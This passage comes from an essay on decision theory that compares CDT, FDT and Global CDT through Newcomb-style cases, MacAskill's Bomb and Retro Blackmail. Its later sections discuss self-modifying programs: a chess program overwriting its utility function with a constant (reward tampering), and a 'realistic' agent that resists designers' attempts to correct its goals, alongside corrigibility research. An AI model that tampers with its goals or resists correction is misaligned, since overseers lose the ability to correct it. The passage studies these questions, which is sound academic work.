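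He therefore applies the test only to problems in which everyone who makes the same decision gets the same payoff, however they arrived at it. The alphabetical case fails this condition, and so does Newcomb's Revenge, where everyone should take both boxes but only some find the million. Newcomb's problem meets the condition if the predictor is accurate. But a causal decision theorist can say that the payoff there depends on what the program was like when the predictor copied it, and that its decision on Tuesday is only evidence of this. Counting the problem as fair requires thinking that the payoff depends on the decision itself, which is what the two sides disagree about.

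Stability alone also can't show that a rule is correct. Yudkowsky imagines an agent so proud of following CDT that no sum of money would persuade him to change. He is perfectly stable because he places enormous value on staying as he is.

The other main reply is that a rule can be worth adopting without being correct. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, much as consequentialists answer critics by separating the right act from the right motive. CDT could be the correct standard for judging acts even if it recommends following a different procedure.

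MacAskill suggests judging acts, characters, rules and everything else by their expected effects, and calls this view Global CDT. On this view, it may be right to be someone who cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemmas, even though each act of defecting would also be right. This is Parfit's position about Ruth, applied to decision rules. MacAskill denies that the view makes any one thing both rational and irrational, because the disposition to cooperate is rational but the act of cooperating is not.

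This removes the apparent contradiction, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what to put in a program, because the rule a program starts with affects the rule it ends up with. It wouldn't matter that CDT drops out if it led every program to the same excellent procedure. But Son-of-CDT treats predictions made before the rewrite differently from those made after, and it still pays the blackmailer who copied its code before the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't leave the choice of a decision rule to the program itself.

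### A rule that needs no advance commitment

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treats a choice as the output of an abstract computation that may also be running elsewhere. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) develop this idea into a theory usually called FDT. An agent following FDT asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everywhere that function is computed.

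Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. They say that both calculators *subjunctively depend* on the same function. In their view, a good predictor contains something like a second calculator, so her prediction depends on the agent's decision function and is not merely correlated with it.

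An FDT program would take one box in both of Tuesday's games, no matter when the predictors copied its code, and could expect $1,980,000. It would cooperate with its copy at time 4 even if it had missed the chance to rewrite itself at time 1. It would also refuse to pay the blackmailer, who would see this in the original code and never release the virus.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents don't need binding commitments because they can "adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly." At noon on Monday, the CDT program calculates which disposition would be best to have from then on, and the result can depend on when it does the calculation. An FDT program calculates which output of its function would be best each time it makes a choice. In these cases the result is the same early or late, so the program gains nothing by acquiring a disposition beforehand or by dropping it once the boxes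 are full.

FDT and EDT disagree about Spohn's example of the gene that causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Under EDT, a person should avoid smoking because it is evidence of the gene, but under FDT she should smoke because the gene doesn't compute her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist who can bind himself early would eagerly commit to one box before the scan, but would see no point in committing not to smoke. In both cases, FDT recommends the act that he would have committed to.

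Choosing whole policies in advance, as in Meacham's cohesive decision theory, would not be enough to get all these results. Soares and Fallenstein note that a causal version of policy selection still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it treats the copy's policy as separate from the program's own. FDT requires an account of what would happen if the function itself had a different output. But the function can't have a different output, just as 6288 + 1048 can't equal a different number, and Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of this case.

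MacAskill thinks this leaves FDT unable to give definite advice. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't computing anybody's decision function, so FDT would seem to recommend taking both boxes, although the argument that one-boxers get rich applies just as well here. He also imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none. Whether it computes the same function depends on what the sign means there, and MacAskill doubts that there is any deeper fact about it. This seems a serious problem when the predictor is a psychologist with a few notes, but it is less pressing for two copies of one program on identical machines, where FDT is most persuasive.

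### The bomb in the open box

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb. Hugo is the last person in the universe and has a happy life. He has to take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb, and if he takes it he will slowly burn to death. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated him to find out which he would take. She put a bomb in the left box if she predicted he would take the right one, and put nothing in it otherwise. She left a note saying she predicted he would take the right box. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict Hugo's choices again.

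Under both CDT and EDT, Hugo should pay the $100. Under FDT, he should take the bomb. If his decision function gave the output "left," the predictor's simulation would have given it too, so the box would almost certainly have been empty and he would have saved his money. If burning to death is as bad for him as losing $D$ dollars, then before the prediction the two dispositions have expected costs of roughly

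$$\text{left: } 10^{-24} \times D \qquad\qquad \text{right: } 100$$

So the disposition to take the left box is better unless $D$ is greater than $10^{26}$. But Hugo can see the bomb. MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, on which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring him should take the one that is best for him. Any theory on which Hugo should take the left box and burn violates this principle.

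*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies that people who would take the left box virtually never find themselves in Hugo's position. In all but one of a trillion trillion cases, they find the box empty and keep their $100. This is true, and it shows that their disposition is a very good bet, but it doesn't show what Hugo would gain by burning now that the bet has gone wrong.

Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's essay, defends the verdict on more general grounds. He thinks nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to face it. The description of Bomb includes the chance that the predictor errs, so he thinks we may judge Hugo's policy by the probabilities that held before he saw the bomb. MacAskill objects that this would have absurd results elsewhere. Someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and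 prefers hummus, would have to choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by the earlier probabilities is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer, so new information still counts. This answers the sandwich example, but in Bomb the best policy by those probabilities is to disregard what Hugo can see, which was MacAskill's complaint.

Another commenter noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulated Hugo sees. If he saw an empty left box, he would take it. A bomb would then show the real Hugo that the predictor had made a mistake, and he could take the right box without having been a less profitable kind of person. The objection therefore works only if the simulated Hugo also sees the bomb.

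With that detail settled, Bomb has the same structure as Parfit's island case. Ruth's disposition to ignore threats was worth having because Carl would almost never threaten her, but he forgot and threatened her. Hugo's disposition is worth having because the predictor almost never errs, but this time she did. In both cases, the only situation in which they can act on the disposition is one in which doing so kills them.

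But Ruth could have had a better disposition, with an exception for threats that were obviously accidental. Hugo can't improve his in the same way. If he takes the left box except when he sees a bomb in it, then he would take the right box on seeing a bomb, and the predictor will put one in the left. Ruth also changed herself on purpose, which changed what Carl did. If the predictor died before Hugo was born, he never had a chance to influence her, so even a causal decision theorist who planned ahead would have had no reason to acquire the disposition.

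### When a program would change its goals

The programs discussed so far change their decision rule but keep their goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study a program that can change its goals or its policy, the rule that determines its acts. At each step it chooses an act and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. Its utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less.

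They imagine a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and that the program would earn an average of 0.4 per step by playing normally. Normal play is then worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

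A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. It sees that typing the command would raise its value from 4 to 10, the highest possible, so it types the command and stops caring about chess. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy will keep making the choices. It sees no difference between keeping its code and damaging it, so it may damage it by accident. A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and knows that its successor will make the choices. It sees that a successor with a constant utility function would have no reason to win, so it doesn't type the command. Ulysses reasons the same way when he judges life on the Sirens' island by what he wants before he hears them.

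Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, it will keep acting optimally by its original utility function even if it changes that policy, at least in situations that actually arise. It may rewrite itself to run faster, for example, but it won't make a change that serves its original goals less well.

An optimal CDT program does gain by changing its rule before Newcomb's problem, as Son-of-CDT illustrates. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that what the agent observes cannot depend on how it has modified itself. Carl, Nell and the Newcomb predictors all violate that assumption because they respond to what an agent is disposed to do. When nobody responds to its dispositions in this way, a rational agent that foresees the effects of its edits has no reason to give itself a disposition that it would later want to lose.

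A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct its goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for goals that give an agent no reason to prevent or cause such updates. One can test whether a goal gives a reason to cause them by capping the value of every state in which the goal has changed at the value that state would have had with the goal unchanged. If the cap changes which acts are best, the original goal gave the agent an incentive to tamper with that goal. By this test, the farmer Frank's original preferences gave him such an incentive, since MacIntosh's reason for advising him to change them was that he would do better with new ones.

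Programs can also edit how they learn, and an edit that looks good on the available evidence can leave a program less able to learn from new evidence. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a standard guarantee of learning survives self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the hypotheses the program could ever reach by editing itself. Capacity is roughly how many different patterns the hypotheses can fit. To keep the guarantee, a program must therefore restrict in advance which hypotheses its edits can reach, even if each edit looks like an improvement.

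### Keeping the right to revert

Suppose the CDT program makes itself a one-boxer at noon on Monday but saves a copy of its old code. Would the predictor, who reads the program at three, consider it unreliable because of the backup?

Whether the program will restore its old code from the backup depends on which rule governs its edits. If the program has changed only the line about boxes, CDT still governs them. On Tuesday it will calculate that restoring the old line is worth $1,000 and restore it. The predictor can foresee this, so she leaves the box empty. This is the revocable disposition that MacIntosh said would reassure nobody. But the program can also change the rule that governs its edits. It will then use the new rule to decide whether to restore the old code. Under that rule, restoring the code in order to take both boxes counts as taking both boxes, so the program won't do it.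 The program loses nothing by keeping the backup, provided that the predictor can read the new rule as well as the line about boxes.

Mintoff hoped for something like this in Frank's case, but Frank might still reconsider and find no reason to help Nell. The program doesn't have that problem, because if it reconsiders, it uses the new rule.

The program might still want to revert for other reasons, such as a bug in the new code. Suppose a clause that allows this is worth $5,000 but raises by $e$ the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing, perhaps because the program could mistake its own one-boxing for a bug. The clause then costs about $1,000,000e$, so it is worth including if $e$ is below half a percent. Like Ruth's exception for the day the rescuers land, the clause has to be narrow enough that a reader can see it won't apply when the old disposition would be profitable.

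A clause for emergencies is harder to keep. In Retro Blackmail, the program is a target because it is free to pay. If Hugo were a program, he could include an instruction to restore CDT whenever he saw a bomb, but the predictor would read that instruction too and put a bomb in the box. The clause would save his life in one case in a trillion trillion and cost him $100 in nearly all the others.
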